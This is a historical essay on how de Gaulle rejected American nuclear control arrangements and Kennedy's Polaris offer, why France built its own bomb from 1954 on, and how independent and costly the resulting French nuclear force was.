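The United States also wanted to store nuclear bombs in France for the American fighter-bombers it kept there under NATO. In *Letter From President de Gaulle to President Eisenhower*, dated 25 May 1959, de Gaulle wrote that France must have a part in any allied decision to use nuclear weapons. Until the United States and Britain agreed to that, France would not allow such weapons on its territory unless it had "complete and permanent control over them". He would accept the Americans alone deciding whether to start a nuclear war if the two countries were not allies, but because they were, such a war would expose France to "total and immediate destruction" whichever side started it.

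De Gaulle doubted that the Americans would use nuclear weapons to defend Europe, but he also feared that they would use them too readily and bring France into a war it had not chosen. Complete French control over American warheads in France would have helped with both dangers, but American law did not allow any government to grant it.

In *Memorandum From Acting Secretary of State Dillon to President Eisenhower*, Douglas Dillon advised Eisenhower on his reply to de Gaulle. He identified three French demands: nuclear cooperation with a French role in decisions on use, a common policy for regions such as Africa, and organised three-power consultation. Dillon wrote that the American government was "unwilling or unable to meet fully these requests", and he doubted that any letter would satisfy de Gaulle. But he thought a flat refusal might provoke de Gaulle into drastic steps, so he recommended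 a brief, friendly answer and a meeting. Eisenhower took this advice in June and conceded nothing in *Letter From President Eisenhower to President de Gaulle*.

De Gaulle still refused, and General Lauris Norstad, the American SACEUR, moved about 200 aircraft to Britain and West Germany. The military effect was small. Fackler (1959) pointed out in *De Gaulle and the nuclear key*, a front-page article in the Munich newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, that NATO had not lost the aircraft and that they made up only about a tenth of the strength of two allied air commands. He also thought them a poor choice for a quarrel about control, because a French general, Jean Valluy, headed the NATO command they came under. But Valluy served as an alliance officer and could not release the warheads.

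Fackler thought France wanted a second key like the one Britain had for Thor. De Gaulle's letter went further, but a second key would still have been useful to him because it would have let France stop the Americans from starting a nuclear war with aircraft based at French airfields. His refusal achieved the same result by removing the aircraft. It did not make France much safer from a war the Americans might start, because they could now use the same aircraft to start one from across the Rhine.

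American officials said the law, as amended in 1958, let them share nuclear secrets only with Britain. According to Time, the French asked why the Americans did not change the law. In November 1959 de Gaulle wrote, in another *Letter From President de Gaulle to President Eisenhower*, that France had to build with its own resources because its allies "do not place sufficient trust in it" to help. France tested a bomb three months later, but in the spring of 1960, according to CVCE's *France and NATO*, the American and British governments still repeatedly refused an agreement on nuclear cooperation, particularly on warheads.

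### What Britain accepted at Nassau

Britain was meanwhile coming to depend on American missiles. In February 1960 it cancelled its own missile, Blue Streak, because of the cost. It planned instead to buy Skybolt, an American air-launched missile, to extend the useful life of the V-bombers, which carried Britain's nuclear weapons.

In December 1962 Kennedy told Macmillan at Nassau that he was cancelling Skybolt, a missile for bombers, for American use. It was late and over budget, and the United States had other weapons. According to The American Presidency Project's *Joint Statement Following Discussions With Prime Minister Macmillan*, Kennedy offered to continue Skybolt as a joint project, with each country paying half of the remaining development cost. Macmillan declined because of doubts about whether the missile would work, when it would be ready and what it would finally cost. Kennedy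 then suggested Hound Dog, another missile for bombers, which Macmillan declined on technical grounds. Macmillan then asked for Polaris, a ballistic missile already in service on US Navy submarines.

The terms for Polaris were as follows:

- The United States would supply the missiles "on a continuing basis", without warheads, and would look into providing support facilities.
- Britain would build the submarines and make the warheads.
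- Britain would assign the force to NATO, which would choose its targets under alliance plans.
- Britain would make this force available for a multilateral NATO nuclear force, to which the United States would contribute at least as much. Both governments would do their best to bring it about.
- The British force would serve the defence of the alliance "except where H.M.G. may decide that supreme national interests are at stake". ("H.M.G." is Her Majesty's Government.)

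The last clause mattered most because it let Britain alone judge when its supreme national interests were at stake. The statement did not define those interests or require American or NATO agreement. Britain's submarines would normally be part of NATO's plans, but in an extreme crisis a British prime minister could take them back and decide whether to use them without asking anyone.

Some commentators in Britain and America doubted that the agreement made Britain's nuclear force independent. The Spectator (1962) called it a compromise in which Macmillan kept a British striking force and the Americans got some progress towards the single command they wanted. Time's *Beyond Skybolt* judged that the agreement gave Macmillan something to show at home but "will not really provide" an independent deterrent, partly because Britain had no submarines to carry the missiles.

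The political conditions soon eased. In April 1963 Rusk (1963), the American secretary of state, assured the British ambassador in writing that the United States would still supply the Polaris missiles if other parts of the Nassau plan failed. Britain had promised to work for a multilateral force, but its supply of missiles did not depend on one existing.

### The offer to France

Kennedy sent de Gaulle a similar offer and explained it to Hervé Alphand, the French ambassador, at Palm Beach on 29 December. According to *Letter from Hervé Alphand to Maurice Couve de Murville* (Alphand, 1962), Kennedy interpreted the terms generously. The crews would be entirely French. If France's paramount interests were threatened, they would follow only French orders and would not need foreign radio systems to act. Kennedy denied press reports that this exception was narrower.

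Kennedy's examples were Suez and Kuwait. If France or Britain acted alone in such a place and the Soviet Union threatened it with missiles, that country could threaten Moscow or Kiev with Polaris in return. In 1956 Britain and France had faced Soviet threats over Suez without American support. Kennedy was now saying that American missiles could protect them in another such war.

He also told Alphand that he had been reading Gallois. He said an independent French force could be justified, but not by Gallois's arguments, because using nuclear weapons to keep Europe out of Soviet hands "is, and will always be, an essential element of US policy". This was a striking concession from an American president, six months after McNamara had attacked such forces in public. But the president was talking privately to an ambassador he hoped to win over, and the only evidence for the concession is Alphand's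 account.

France had no submarine that could carry the Polaris missiles it was offered, and its warheads weighed 1,543 pounds, about twice what the missile could lift, according to Time's *The Cautious Amorist*. France would almost certainly need American help with both submarines and warheads. Officials in Washington said that the terms for France could be "similar" to Britain's but not "identical" without drastic changes in American law. Alphand sensed that the American position on warheads might change, and the American ambassador in Paris told de Gaulle that there was plenty of room to negotiate.

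The second problem was money. Kennedy said France could buy Polaris and keep building other weapons independently, but he admitted that paying for both would strain its economy. According to a *Paris-Match* report that *Time* repeated, de Gaulle told his ministers, "We cannot accept Polaris missiles and, at the same time, pursue our national effort."

### The press conference of 14 January 1963

De Gaulle had first answered Kennedy politely, calling the proposal interesting and important. He gave his public answer to about 800 journalists at the Elysée. Steininger (1996), in *Grossbritannien und de Gaulle*, counts three refusals that afternoon: British entry into the European Economic Community, the multilateral force and Polaris. The radio reporter Yves Courrière broadcast long extracts the same day in *Conférence de presse de Charles De Gaulle* (Courrière, 1963). In these extracts, de Gaulle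 gave reasons of principle as well as practical ones.

De Gaulle began by saying that France could not fight a great modern war alone and took having allies for granted. But he argued that a great people must also keep the power to decide for itself and the means to defend that power, because alliances have no absolute virtue. He praised Kennedy's determination over Cuba, but publicly repeated the doubt he had raised with him in 1961. Nobody, he said, even in America, could say whether or how the Americans would use nuclear weapons to defend Europe.

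He then said that buying Polaris was not a current question for France. The missiles would be of no real use, he said, because France had neither the submarines to launch them nor the thermonuclear warheads to arm them. It would have both one day, but that would take a long time, and by then Polaris might not be worth much and France would probably have missiles of its own.

The technical argument had a sound basis. France did not test a thermonuclear bomb until 1968, and Alphand had reported Kennedy's view that nobody could say when French industry would produce a warhead for Polaris. But if the missing parts had been the main obstacle, de Gaulle would have had good reason to find out whether the Americans would help with them. Alphand thought Kennedy very much wanted de Gaulle to postpone a final decision until the two sides had discussed the offer in depth. De Gaulle refused publicly sixteen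 days after the lunch at Palm Beach. It seems likely that the principle decided the matter and the technical problems made the refusal easier to explain.

Kennedy thought so too. At a press conference that August, he said that Britain had been prepared to put its bombers and Polaris under NATO and that the French had found this unsatisfactory (NZPA-Reuter, *U.S. May Offer Nuclear Assistance To France*). He first called it a condition, then corrected himself to "proposal".

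Gaullists also doubted that the exception for supreme national interests would work in practice. To use it, a country whose submarines followed NATO's plans would have to take them back during a nuclear crisis, perhaps within hours, while its allies were counting on them. A right to withdraw the submarines at that point is worth less than never having committed them. The objection was weaker against Polaris as Kennedy described it, with French crews and communications, than against a fleet in which no state had its own ship.

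### The multilateral force

The Nassau statement used the word "multilateral" without settling what it meant. Kennedy told Alphand that he did not know who would command a multilateral force or who would decide to use it. He wanted the force to discourage other European states, above all West Germany, from building nuclear weapons by giving them "the impression" of having some at their disposal. Alphand replied that nobody had ever found a way to do this, and he did not see how it would keep the Germans and others from eventually wanting their own weapons.

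The American government went on to promote a version of the multilateral force, or MLF, that would have consisted of 25 surface ships with Polaris missiles and crews drawn from several NATO countries. According to Time's *The Razor's Edge*, the French force could then deliver about three megatons in all, while the MLF would carry 200. Members would have shared far more destructive power than France could build. But the United States would have kept ultimate control over its use, so the MLF could not have helped a member that wanted to fire when Washington did not.

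French officials objected that the MLF would start West Germany on the way to becoming a nuclear power. Time asked how the Germans could be kept, in the long run, from wanting the status that de Gaulle wanted for France, and thought the French had no answer. West Germany gave the MLF restrained support. Britain, having secured its missiles, never joined. It proposed instead that the allies pool weapons they already had or planned, but largely left out its Polaris submarines. According to Martins, this did not appeal to the Germans because it would have kept them unequal. The allies eventually dropped all these schemes, partly because they expected a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

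### The offer of 1963 and Ball's case against it

In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators in Moscow were close to a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. France still needed tests to develop its weapons. Kennedy's advisers considered a deal in which de Gaulle would sign the treaty and the United States would give France the technical information it would otherwise get from testing.

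In the same memorandum in which he doubted a French guarantee for West Germany, Ball gave the case for the offer before arguing against it. De Gaulle would not sign the treaty without something in return, and continued French tests might give the Soviet Union an excuse to leave it. The United States had already helped Britain, and by offering France the Nassau terms it had arguably given up any objection to helping France. Ball thought these arguments had weight but that the dangers outweighed them.

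He did not believe that French tests would wreck the treaty. He thought Soviet leaders wanted it because it would help keep nuclear weapons out of Chinese and German hands, and that Khrushchev was not afraid of a French bomb. American help for France was more likely to cause trouble, because China would demand the same help from Moscow.

Ball's greatest worry was West Germany. The United States would be asking it to sign a treaty confirming its non-nuclear status while helping France with nuclear weapons. Ball thought the Germans became dangerous when they were isolated and had a grievance, and seeing French and American scientists work together would give them a grievance that might grow for years. Other allies would conclude that de Gaulle's way of treating Washington was the right one, and that "we are susceptible to blackmail". Newly independent countries would see the rich West sharing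 the bomb only among white nations. Making the offer would cause much of this damage even if de Gaulle turned it down.

Ball could have accepted all these drawbacks if an effective French force had been good for the United States, but he was sure it was not. He argued that de Gaulle wanted the force so that he could "frustrate American policy" when the two countries disagreed, not to add to American power. If de Gaulle ever accepted the Nassau terms, Ball believed, he would interpret "supreme national interest" in a peculiarly Gaullist way and withdraw his force whenever it suited him.

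If Kennedy went ahead anyway, Ball wanted the letter to say plainly that France must assign its force to NATO on terms at least as firm as Britain's. The draft offered only to explore ways of providing technical information for "your program". From that wording, de Gaulle might think the Americans had finally agreed to help him on his own terms, and feel cheated when he learned otherwise.

Ball was partly right. The treaty survived even though France did not sign it and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974. But he also expected delay and rising costs to push de Gaulle towards cooperation in NATO, and within three years de Gaulle had taken France out of the integrated command. He hoped that a Labour government might begin to give up Britain's nuclear force if the United States did not help France, but Labour kept Polaris after winning the 1964 election.

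De Gaulle rejected the treaty on 29 July. Three days later, Kennedy said at a press conference that he recognised France as a nuclear power under the Atomic Energy Act, so the law would allow an exchange of information. Officials had said in January that the law was an obstacle to giving France the same terms as Britain, but Kennedy's statement suggests that politics had become the larger obstacle. He linked any help to cooperation in NATO's defence, and Time's *Ring-Around-the-Rockets* described the proposed exchange as nuclear know-how in return for French acceptance of some form of multilateral deterrent. After the three powers signed the treaty, Ball (1963) argued in *A Further Nuclear Offer to General De Gaulle* that de Gaulle would accept help only without political conditions. The American and French governments reached no agreement, though the United States secretly helped the French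 programme in the 1970s.

### The offers compared

The table covers the four powers over a weapon that dual-key arrangements divided among allies, and the terms on which France could have withdrawn. Several terms were still unsettled when France refused.

| Offer | Owns the delivery vehicle | Holds the warhead | Orders use | Can block use | Exit | French answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles at French sites, 1957–58 | Probably France, as Britain owned Thor | The United States | Probably both governments together | Probably either government | Never negotiated | Refused |
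| American bombs for American aircraft in France, 1959 | The United States | The United States | The American president, or SACEUR if the president delegates | The United States | France could refuse to host the bombs | Refused without full French control |
| Polaris, December 1962 | France | France, once it had a light enough warhead | Unsettled for NATO use; France alone in an extreme crisis | France, through its own crews | France could take its force back if it judged supreme national interests at stake | Refused, 14 January 1963 |
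| MLF, from 1963 | The members jointly | The joint fleet, under ultimate American control | Unsettled, but only with American consent | The United States | Unsettled | Refused |
| Technical help, 1963 | France | France | France, with its force assigned to NATO | France | Ball wanted terms at least as firm as Britain's | No agreement |

Unlike the other offers, Polaris gave the United States no veto over a French launch. A French president could have fired the missiles at Moscow on his own authority, which was the power de Gaulle said France needed. He refused them anyway because he objected to placing the force under NATO in normal times, and to a purchase that would have taken money from French missiles and left France buying from the United States.

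### Why the same terms suited Britain

The United States made similar offers to both countries, but Britain was better placed to use Polaris. Britain had tested its first atomic bomb in 1952 and had hydrogen bombs by 1962. Under a 1958 agreement, it exchanged weapons information with the United States and could buy an American reactor for its first nuclear submarine. It had the industry to build submarines for Polaris, and the American sale covered the missile's launch compartment as well as the missile, according to The New Arab's *Polaris and the history of Britain's nuclear weapons* (2016). Britain lacked a missile, having just lost two, and Polaris filled that gap. France also lacked the warhead and the submarine, and the Nassau terms promised it neither.

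Accepting was also politically easier for Britain. It already worked within NATO's integrated command and was willing to assign its bombers to the alliance, so assigning submarines as well changed little. De Gaulle had withdrawn the French Mediterranean fleet from NATO in 1959 and would have had to reverse his policy to accept. Macmillan also badly needed a replacement for Skybolt, and Kennedy worried that Macmillan might fall from power and that a British government less friendly to the alliance would follow. Kennedy acknowledged to Alphand that de Gaulle, by contrast, was not asking for anything.

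Britain got a good deal. Polaris already worked, and its range of about 1,800 miles was nearly twice the range planned for Skybolt. Britain avoided the cost and risk of developing such a missile, kept its own warheads and crews, and could use the force independently in an extreme crisis. In return, it promised to work toward a multilateral force, which was never created.

Britain also came to depend on the United States for later missiles. In the 1970s the Soviet Union was building defences against ballistic missiles, and British governments of both parties paid for a new warhead system, Chevaline, so that Polaris could get through them. To replace Polaris, Britain chose the American Trident C-4 missile in 1980, then switched to the newer D-5 in 1982. It has not built a long-range ballistic missile of its own since giving up Blue Streak.

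Trident still divides control as the Nassau agreement did. Britain builds the submarines and warheads, and its prime minister can order a launch without an American code or consent. The missiles come from a stock shared with the US Navy, which services them at Kings Bay in Georgia. If an American government ended the arrangement, a British submarine already at sea could still fire. But Britain would have to maintain its missiles without the American base, and eventually design a successor with an industry that has not built a ballistic missile since the early 1960s. De Gaulle faced the same choice before France had given up any of the work, and he chose to have France do all of it.

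## Was distrust of America the cause of the French bomb?

Other people started the French bomb programme, before any Soviet missile could reach New York. When de Gaulle turned down Polaris in January 1963, France had been working towards a bomb for more than ten years, and he had governed it for fewer than five of them. De Gaulle and Gallois did reason that once Soviet missiles could reach New York, no American president would risk the city for Paris. In the familiar story, this reasoning led de Gaulle to give France its own force.

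*Histoire de la dissuasion nucléaire française* (2026), by Florian Galleri, Benoît Grémare and Yannick Pincé, retells the history of the French bomb. In Diploweb's *Entretien. Quelle est l’histoire de la dissuasion nucléaire française ?* (2026), Pincé rejected the idea that de Gaulle created it. De Gaulle signed the order that set up the French atomic energy commission, the CEA, in 1945, and Pincé grants that he played an essential part later. But Pincé gives most of the credit to the Fourth Republic, France's parliamentary regime from 1946 to 1958. He even traces the programme back to before the war, when the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team filed a patent that contained the principle of a bomb. That goes too far, since filing a patent did not commit the government to building one.

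Historians have long known about the earlier decisions. Vaïsse (1992), in *Le choix atomique de la France (1945-1958)*, wrote that France had taken an interest in the bomb before de Gaulle's Fifth Republic. Historians still disagree about the motives for those decisions.

### The decisions before June 1958

In 1952 the French parliament approved a five-year plan for atomic energy, centred on reactors that would make plutonium. Plutonium can fuel a reactor or a bomb, so ministers did not yet have to say which they wanted. Pincé dates the real development of a military programme from this plan.

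The next step came under Pierre Mendès France, who became prime minister in June 1954. That year NATO adopted the "New Look", an American strategy of answering a Soviet attack with nuclear weapons from the start. The historian Georges-Henri Soutou described the French reaction at a colloquium published as CEA and Fondation Charles de Gaulle's *La dissuasion nucléaire française depuis De Gaulle* (2025). On 10 September the government's defence committee concluded that France would be "totally marginalised" without its own nuclear weapons. On 26 December a meeting under Mendès France decided to begin technical work "that could lead to the atomic bomb".

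The wording was cautious because much of the early work was the same for civil and military purposes. Soutou says he knows from participants that they understood they were choosing the weapon. Historians depend heavily on such memories for this meeting. According to *L’historiographie française relative au nucléaire* (2011), General Jean Crépin's testimony revealed new information about it.

Guy Mollet, the Socialist prime minister during the Suez crisis, asked soon afterwards for a nuclear test site and ordered a prototype of the Mirage IV, the first French nuclear bomber. In April 1958 Félix Gaillard, one of his successors, ordered preparations for a first test in early 1960, and de Gaulle kept to that date.

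The table sets these decisions beside the Soviet threat to American territory as Gallois himself dated it.

| Date | French decision | Soviet threat to American territory |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 | Five-year plan for plutonium | Slight; the American lead was overwhelming |
| December 1954 | Mendès France begins work that could lead to a bomb | A hydrogen bomb, but no means of delivering it to America |
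| Late 1956 | Mollet asks for a test site and orders a bomber | The same |
| November 1957 | Military atomic cooperation with West Germany and Italy | A new missile able to carry a hydrogen bomb to America |
| April 1958 | Gaillard orders a test for early 1960 | The same |
| June 1958 | De Gaulle returns and ends that cooperation | The same |

Three of the first decisions in the French nuclear programme came before American cities were in danger, so the programme is unlikely to have started from doubt that America would risk those cities for Europe. By Gallois's own account, the American threat to retaliate for an attack on Europe was still believable in 1954.

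The committee's stated reason in September 1954 was that France would be marginalised. NATO had just decided to rely on nuclear weapons more heavily and earlier in a war, and a member without any could expect little say in how the alliance used them. De Gaulle's worry in 1961 was nearly the opposite, that the Americans might not use them at all. The view that distrust of America led to the bomb does have some support. Soutou, whom Jurgensen quotes, has written that the leaders of 1954 wanted reassurance in case the American guarantee eroded or disappeared, "but from within NATO". They were right to plan ahead, since a bomb takes years to build and France had no operational force until 1964.

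### What French leaders learned from Suez

In July 1956 Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal Company, in which British and French shareholders owned large stakes. That autumn France and Britain joined Israel in attacking Egypt, without telling the American government. Eisenhower opposed the war and put financial pressure on Britain. The British cabinet decided to stop, and the French, whose troops were under a British commander, had to stop too.

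French leaders could draw several lessons from this. The United States would support France only where their interests matched, and they did not match in North Africa and the Middle East. A nuclear power could threaten France over its interests there, as the Soviet Union had just done, and France could not threaten it in return. Britain, France's partner in the operation, would give way to the United States under pressure.

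Frédéric Fogacci, another historian at the CEA and Fondation Charles de Gaulle colloquium, says the humiliation of Suez accelerated French officers' turn towards an independent deterrent. Vaïsse also finds that the decision to build a bomb became clearer after the crisis. Mollet's orders for a test site and a bomber support both accounts. Neither had a civil use, so his government could no longer describe the programme as research that might or might not end in a weapon.

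It is less clear that a bomb would have helped. Britain had tested one in 1952, and it gave way before France did. In Egypt, France had lacked the freedom to act against American wishes, not protection against an invasion.

Britain and France also drew opposite conclusions from their defeat at Suez. Britain repaired its relations with Washington and by July 1958 had an agreement on sharing nuclear secrets. France could not qualify for such help under American law because it had no bomb. Suez therefore explains why Mollet moved when he did, but not, by itself, why France went on alone.

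### A bomb with West Germany and Italy

France at first worked with West Germany and Italy. On 25 November 1957, seven weeks after Sputnik, the three governments signed a protocol on cooperation in conventional arms and in "military applications of atomic energy". On 8 April 1958 they agreed to build an isotope separation plant at Pierrelatte, in southern France. Such a plant can enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. Jurgensen connects these agreements with European efforts to depend less on Washington and to gain a voice in NATO.

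It is still uncertain what the three governments meant to build. Soutou thinks they were serious about making a weapon, although it was then far beyond their means. Jenny Raflik-Grenouilleau, a historian of France's relations with NATO, asked at the colloquium whether they intended a French bomb to serve the Europeans or a European bomb to serve NATO. She is not certain that French leaders agreed among themselves or ever really chose.

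In the same year France accepted Honest John rockets, short-range American nuclear weapons, for its forces in the alliance. Gaillard's government was also discussing American missile sites in France. So when Europeans had new reason to doubt the American guarantee, French ministers were simultaneously pursuing a national bomb, a joint bomb with their neighbours, and weapons under American control. Each could be a sensible response to that doubt. A government that fears its protector may fail it can build its own force, pool resources with others in the same position, or host the protector's weapons to bind it more closely to the country's defence.

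De Gaulle ended the cooperation with West Germany and Italy almost as soon as he returned to power, and France later completed the Pierrelatte plant by itself. He was slower to give up on American help. According to Raflik-Grenouilleau, French officials still hoped that Congress would relax the McMahon Act, and in July 1958 de Gaulle told Dulles that France was far behind the United States but would certainly have the bomb. He could seek this help and still doubt American promises, because the United States could withdraw a promise in a crisis but could not take back knowledge it had already shared.

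### Equality with Britain

Vaïsse concludes that competition among allies did more to shape France's decision to build the bomb than the threat from the enemy. On this view, the French compared themselves with Britain, which had a bomb and influence in Washington, and would have wanted the same whether or not they trusted the Americans.

Much of the evidence is consistent with a French concern for status. Soutou finds that the founders of the programme "aspired to the same status as the British". In its history of its own military division, CEA (2025) says the political decision rested on the principle that France would not unilaterally renounce a weapon that other powers possessed. Raflik-Grenouilleau finds that French governments were sensitive about having a lower nuclear status than Britain and about being treated like West Germany. Kennedy touched on the second concern in a letter of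 December 1961, when he objected that a French force would leave him with few arguments against equal treatment for the Germans.

De Gaulle's resentment could also be personal. Vernon Walters, Eisenhower's interpreter, remembered him asking why the Americans would not tell him what a thousand Soviet corporals already knew. American leaders came to see a desire for status behind most French demands. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* describes French refusals to put air forces under NATO command as part of "the pressures for a tripartite status in the world". But de Gaulle was obstructing these leaders, and it suited them to treat his objections as vanity.

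The desire for rank explains less well the agreements of 1957, in which France offered West Germany a share in the nuclear weapons that were supposed to set France above it. It also makes it hard to explain why de Gaulle publicly refused Polaris when Kennedy offered it on terms similar to Britain's. One can reply that he wanted the rank of a state that owed its weapons to nobody, but this explanation includes the wish for independence and so is no longer an alternative to it.

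### West Germany's new army

The dates fit a German explanation better than any other, at least in 1954. In May 1952 France, West Germany and four other states signed a treaty for a European Defence Community, which would have placed their soldiers in a common army. Jurgensen writes that the treaty would also have prevented a French military nuclear programme, and that this was one of the main reasons the French parliament rejected it on 30 August 1954. She was a CEA official when she wrote this, and many deputies were thinking at least as much about German soldiers and the loss of a French army. Eleven days after the vote, the defence committee met and warned that France would be marginalised. In October, before the December meeting, the allies agreed to let West Germany rearm inside NATO instead, and West Germany promised not to make nuclear weapons on its territory.

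France was about to lose its military lead on the continent, and a nuclear bomb was the one weapon West Germany had agreed not to build. Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, was evidently suspicious and told the French ambassador in the early 1960s that he wondered whom the bomb was meant to be used against. Badalassi and Gloriant report in *France, Germany, and Nuclear Deterrence* that historians long saw the French force as the clearest expression of France's wish to stay superior to West Germany.

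Badalassi and Gloriant find that reading too narrow. Archives opened since the 2000s show that French leaders supported West German interests at several critical moments, as de Gaulle did during the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963. A wish to hold West Germany back is also hard to reconcile with the 1957 protocol. It better explains why de Gaulle cancelled that protocol, and he told Kennedy in 1961 that the dangers of a German bomb would far outweigh its advantages. But neither he nor his predecessors ever had to choose between guarding against Soviet forces and keeping ahead of West Germany, because the same bomb served both purposes.

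### The atomic energy commission and its allies

Perhaps no government needed a strong motive to pursue the bomb. The Fourth Republic went through some twenty governments in twelve years, while the CEA kept working, largely out of public view. Its supporters included politicians and military officers such as Gallois and General Charles Ailleret. Several were close to de Gaulle, including Pierre Guillaumat, who ran the CEA and then became his minister for the armed forces. The contrast between de Gaulle and the Fourth Republic is therefore less sharp than a list of prime ministers suggests.

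Fogacci calls the result a "non-choice". French governments wanted an independent deterrent, reconciliation with West Germany, European integration, the Atlantic alliance and French rule in Algeria, but never decided which took priority. According to a story Fogacci takes from Vaïsse, the scientist Francis Perrin, the CEA's high commissioner, went to see Prime Minister Gaillard in early 1958. Perrin told him that within a few months his people would bring the bomb to the prime minister's courtyard in a wheelbarrow, and that somebody had better decide what to do with it.

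The historian Gabrielle Hecht has made the fullest case for this view. As Larrauri (2014) summarises it, technocratic bodies, above all the CEA, essentially built the bomb as part of the reconstruction of France, and the media then presented it with nationalist enthusiasm. If so, political decisions should have followed technical progress more closely than events abroad. The plutonium plan fits this well, as does Gaillard's order for a test, which he gave when the device was nearly ready. According to the CEA's own history, the political decision of the 1950s coincided with the state of its scientific and industrial work.

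The CEA's persistence can explain why France was able to have a bomb by 1960, but not why it began building the means to deliver one. The CEA could produce plutonium under several governments that had not decided whether to build a bomb, but it could not order a supersonic bomber. Only a prime minister could do that, and Mollet did so just after Suez.

### A state that answers for its own defence

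In May 1961 de Gaulle gave Kennedy a further reason that had little to do with the Soviet Union. He had linked the generals' revolt in Algiers to the habit of serving under an international command. According to the State Department record, he then said that a stable state was almost impossible in France unless people felt that the government was responsible for national defence, and that otherwise they would not obey it. He added that nobody could wage such a terrible war without the people's full support.

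This argument would hold even if America were certain to keep every promise, because French officers would still be taking orders from an American general. It leads directly to refusing integrated command, but less directly to building a bomb. When Kennedy took de Gaulle to want nuclear weapons in national arsenals across Europe, de Gaulle interrupted to correct him. He wanted West Germany and Italy to have national defences without nuclear weapons, and apparently thought their governments could still keep their citizens' obedience.

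The revolt was also a poor example. The generals rose in April 1961 because de Gaulle was preparing to give up Algeria, where the army had spent years fighting a French war under French command. One of their leaders, Maurice Challe, had recently held a NATO post, but his grievance was about Algeria. By then France had tested several bombs, so the revolt could at most illustrate an opinion de Gaulle already held. He had said in November 1959 that if France had to make war, "it must be its war", and that the atomic weapons for it must belong to France.

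Couve de Murville combined this argument with the doubt about the American guarantee in his talk with Ambassador Gavin. According to the State Department telegram, he said that a war under NATO would probably destroy Western Europe, so any nation there would be extremely reluctant to hand responsibility for its defence to NATO or anyone else. He expected that a government that gave that responsibility to SACEUR would face a reaction at home.

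### What the doubt can explain

Doubt about the American guarantee explains little about how the French programme began. At most, French leaders expected the guarantee to weaken and wanted a precaution, but they worried more about influence in NATO and a rearmed West Germany. Similarly, Britain had built its own bomb by 1952, when the United States could still have retaliated for an attack on Europe at little risk to itself.

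Distrust of America influenced the pace of the French bomb programme more than its origin. After Suez, France brought forward work on the test site and the bomber because it distrusted American support in general, rather than the promise to defend France. Sputnik then gave the programme's supporters a better argument, but it probably did not bring the first test much closer, because by early 1958 the CEA expected to finish the device within months whatever ministers thought about American resolve.

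De Gaulle invoked doubts about American guarantees most when he refused shared control, and they contributed to that refusal but do not fully explain it. Gaillard and his ministers knew about Suez and Sputnik, and they still accepted American rockets and looked for partners in Bonn and Rome. De Gaulle faced the same facts a few months later and drew a different conclusion, because he had a stricter idea of what a state must control for itself. Even he applied that idea unevenly, since French forces in West Germany kept American nuclear weapons until France left the integrated command in 1966.

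If the American guarantee had been beyond doubt, France would probably still have had a bomb by about 1960, and de Gaulle would still have disliked serving under an American commander. But he would have found it harder to justify a whole force of bombers, missiles and submarines. Even with the guarantee in doubt, when his government submitted the first bill to fund such a force in December 1960, it used a procedure that passes a bill without a vote unless the deputies bring down the government. The deputies tried to do so three times and failed.

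## How independent was the force that France built?

In 1960, before the first bill to fund the nuclear force reached parliament, the French press was promising that the force would be built without foreign help. One article, reprinted by the French website Anciens Météos, said its design and manufacture would be "exclusively French". By 1972 France had nuclear bombers, missiles in silos and a missile submarine, and no other government could stop a French president from using them. But a capability is sovereign only if the state can also run, maintain and renew it without another state's permission. France refuelled its bombers from American aircraft, ran its first submarine reactor on American uranium and, from 1971, took secret American advice on its missiles.

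### The force in order of arrival

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 1960 | First nuclear test, at Reggane in the Algerian Sahara |
| October 1964 | First Mirage IV bombers operational, at Mont-de-Marsan in the south-west |
| 1967 | Enrichment plant at Pierrelatte complete |
| August 1968 | First thermonuclear test, of more than two megatons, at Fangataufa in French Polynesia |
| August 1971 | First nine missiles in silos on the Plateau d'Albion, in the south-east |
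| January 1972 | First patrol by a missile submarine, *Le Redoutable* |
| April 1972 | Nine more missiles at Albion |
| 1974 | Third missile submarine in service |

Bombers came first because France could not yet build long-range missiles. Thirty-six Mirage IVs entered front-line service between 1964 and 1968, each with a crew of two and a single plutonium bomb. In July 1966 one of them dropped a live bomb near Mururoa atoll in the Pacific to show that aircraft, crew and weapon worked together. Most of these dates come from Patrick Boureille, a historian at the defence ministry's archives, who spoke at the CEA and Fondation Charles de Gaulle colloquium.

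French planners first saw the land-based missiles as a stopgap between the bombers and the submarines, but the first silos were ready only five months before *Le Redoutable* left on patrol. The missiles at Albion had a range of about 3,000 kilometres. The submarine carried sixteen missiles with a range of 2,500 kilometres, each with a 500-kiloton warhead, about eight times the yield of the bombers' weapon. These first submarine warheads were fission weapons boosted with tritium. Thermonuclear warheads did not reach the submarines until the later 1970s, although France had tested a thermonuclear device in 1968.

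The plant at Pierrelatte enriched uranium, raising the share of the isotope that splits most readily. France built it because the United States would not supply enriched uranium for weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The submarines needed enriched uranium as reactor fuel, and officials told de Gaulle that French weapons needed it too. *Unfit for purpose* (2021), a critical study of the early force by Pelopidas and Philippe, says de Gaulle discovered in 1966 that the weapons did not need it. By then the plant, which cost three times its original budget, was nearly finished.

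### What it cost

The cost of the French force is hard to establish because of secrecy, scarce information and imprecise data (Fontanel and Coulomb, *Le coût de l'arme nucléaire et son avantage comparatif*, 2006). The most useful contemporary figures come from Pierre Messmer, the armed forces minister. According to the CIA's *The French Nuclear Strike Force Program* (1963), he wrote in May 1963 that the force took less than 13% of the military budget and would take no more than 25% by 1970. He put all military spending at 5.5% of gross national product, and a report of the Sénat, the upper house of parliament, gives the same share of national income for that year. By these figures, the nuclear force took about 0.7% of national income (13% of 5.5%).

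Messmer's figure is probably too low. The CIA's analysts recalculated the cost using American experience of similar programmes and thought it might be twice as high. Messmer was also defending an unpopular expense, so he had reason to define it narrowly.

Chemins de mémoire (2020), a French government website on military history, puts the force's share of military spending much higher, at 50% in the 1960s and 40% in the 1970s. If that meant the whole defence budget, France would have spent more than 2% of its national income on nuclear weapons. It more likely means spending on equipment. According to the Sénat, capital spending made up just under half of the 1969 defence budget, so 50% of it would be about a quarter of the total, which matches Messmer's ceiling.

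| Estimate | Share of defence budget | Share of national income |
|---|---|---|
| Messmer, 1963 | Under 13% | About 0.7% |
| Messmer's figure doubled, as the CIA thought possible | About 26% | About 1.4% |
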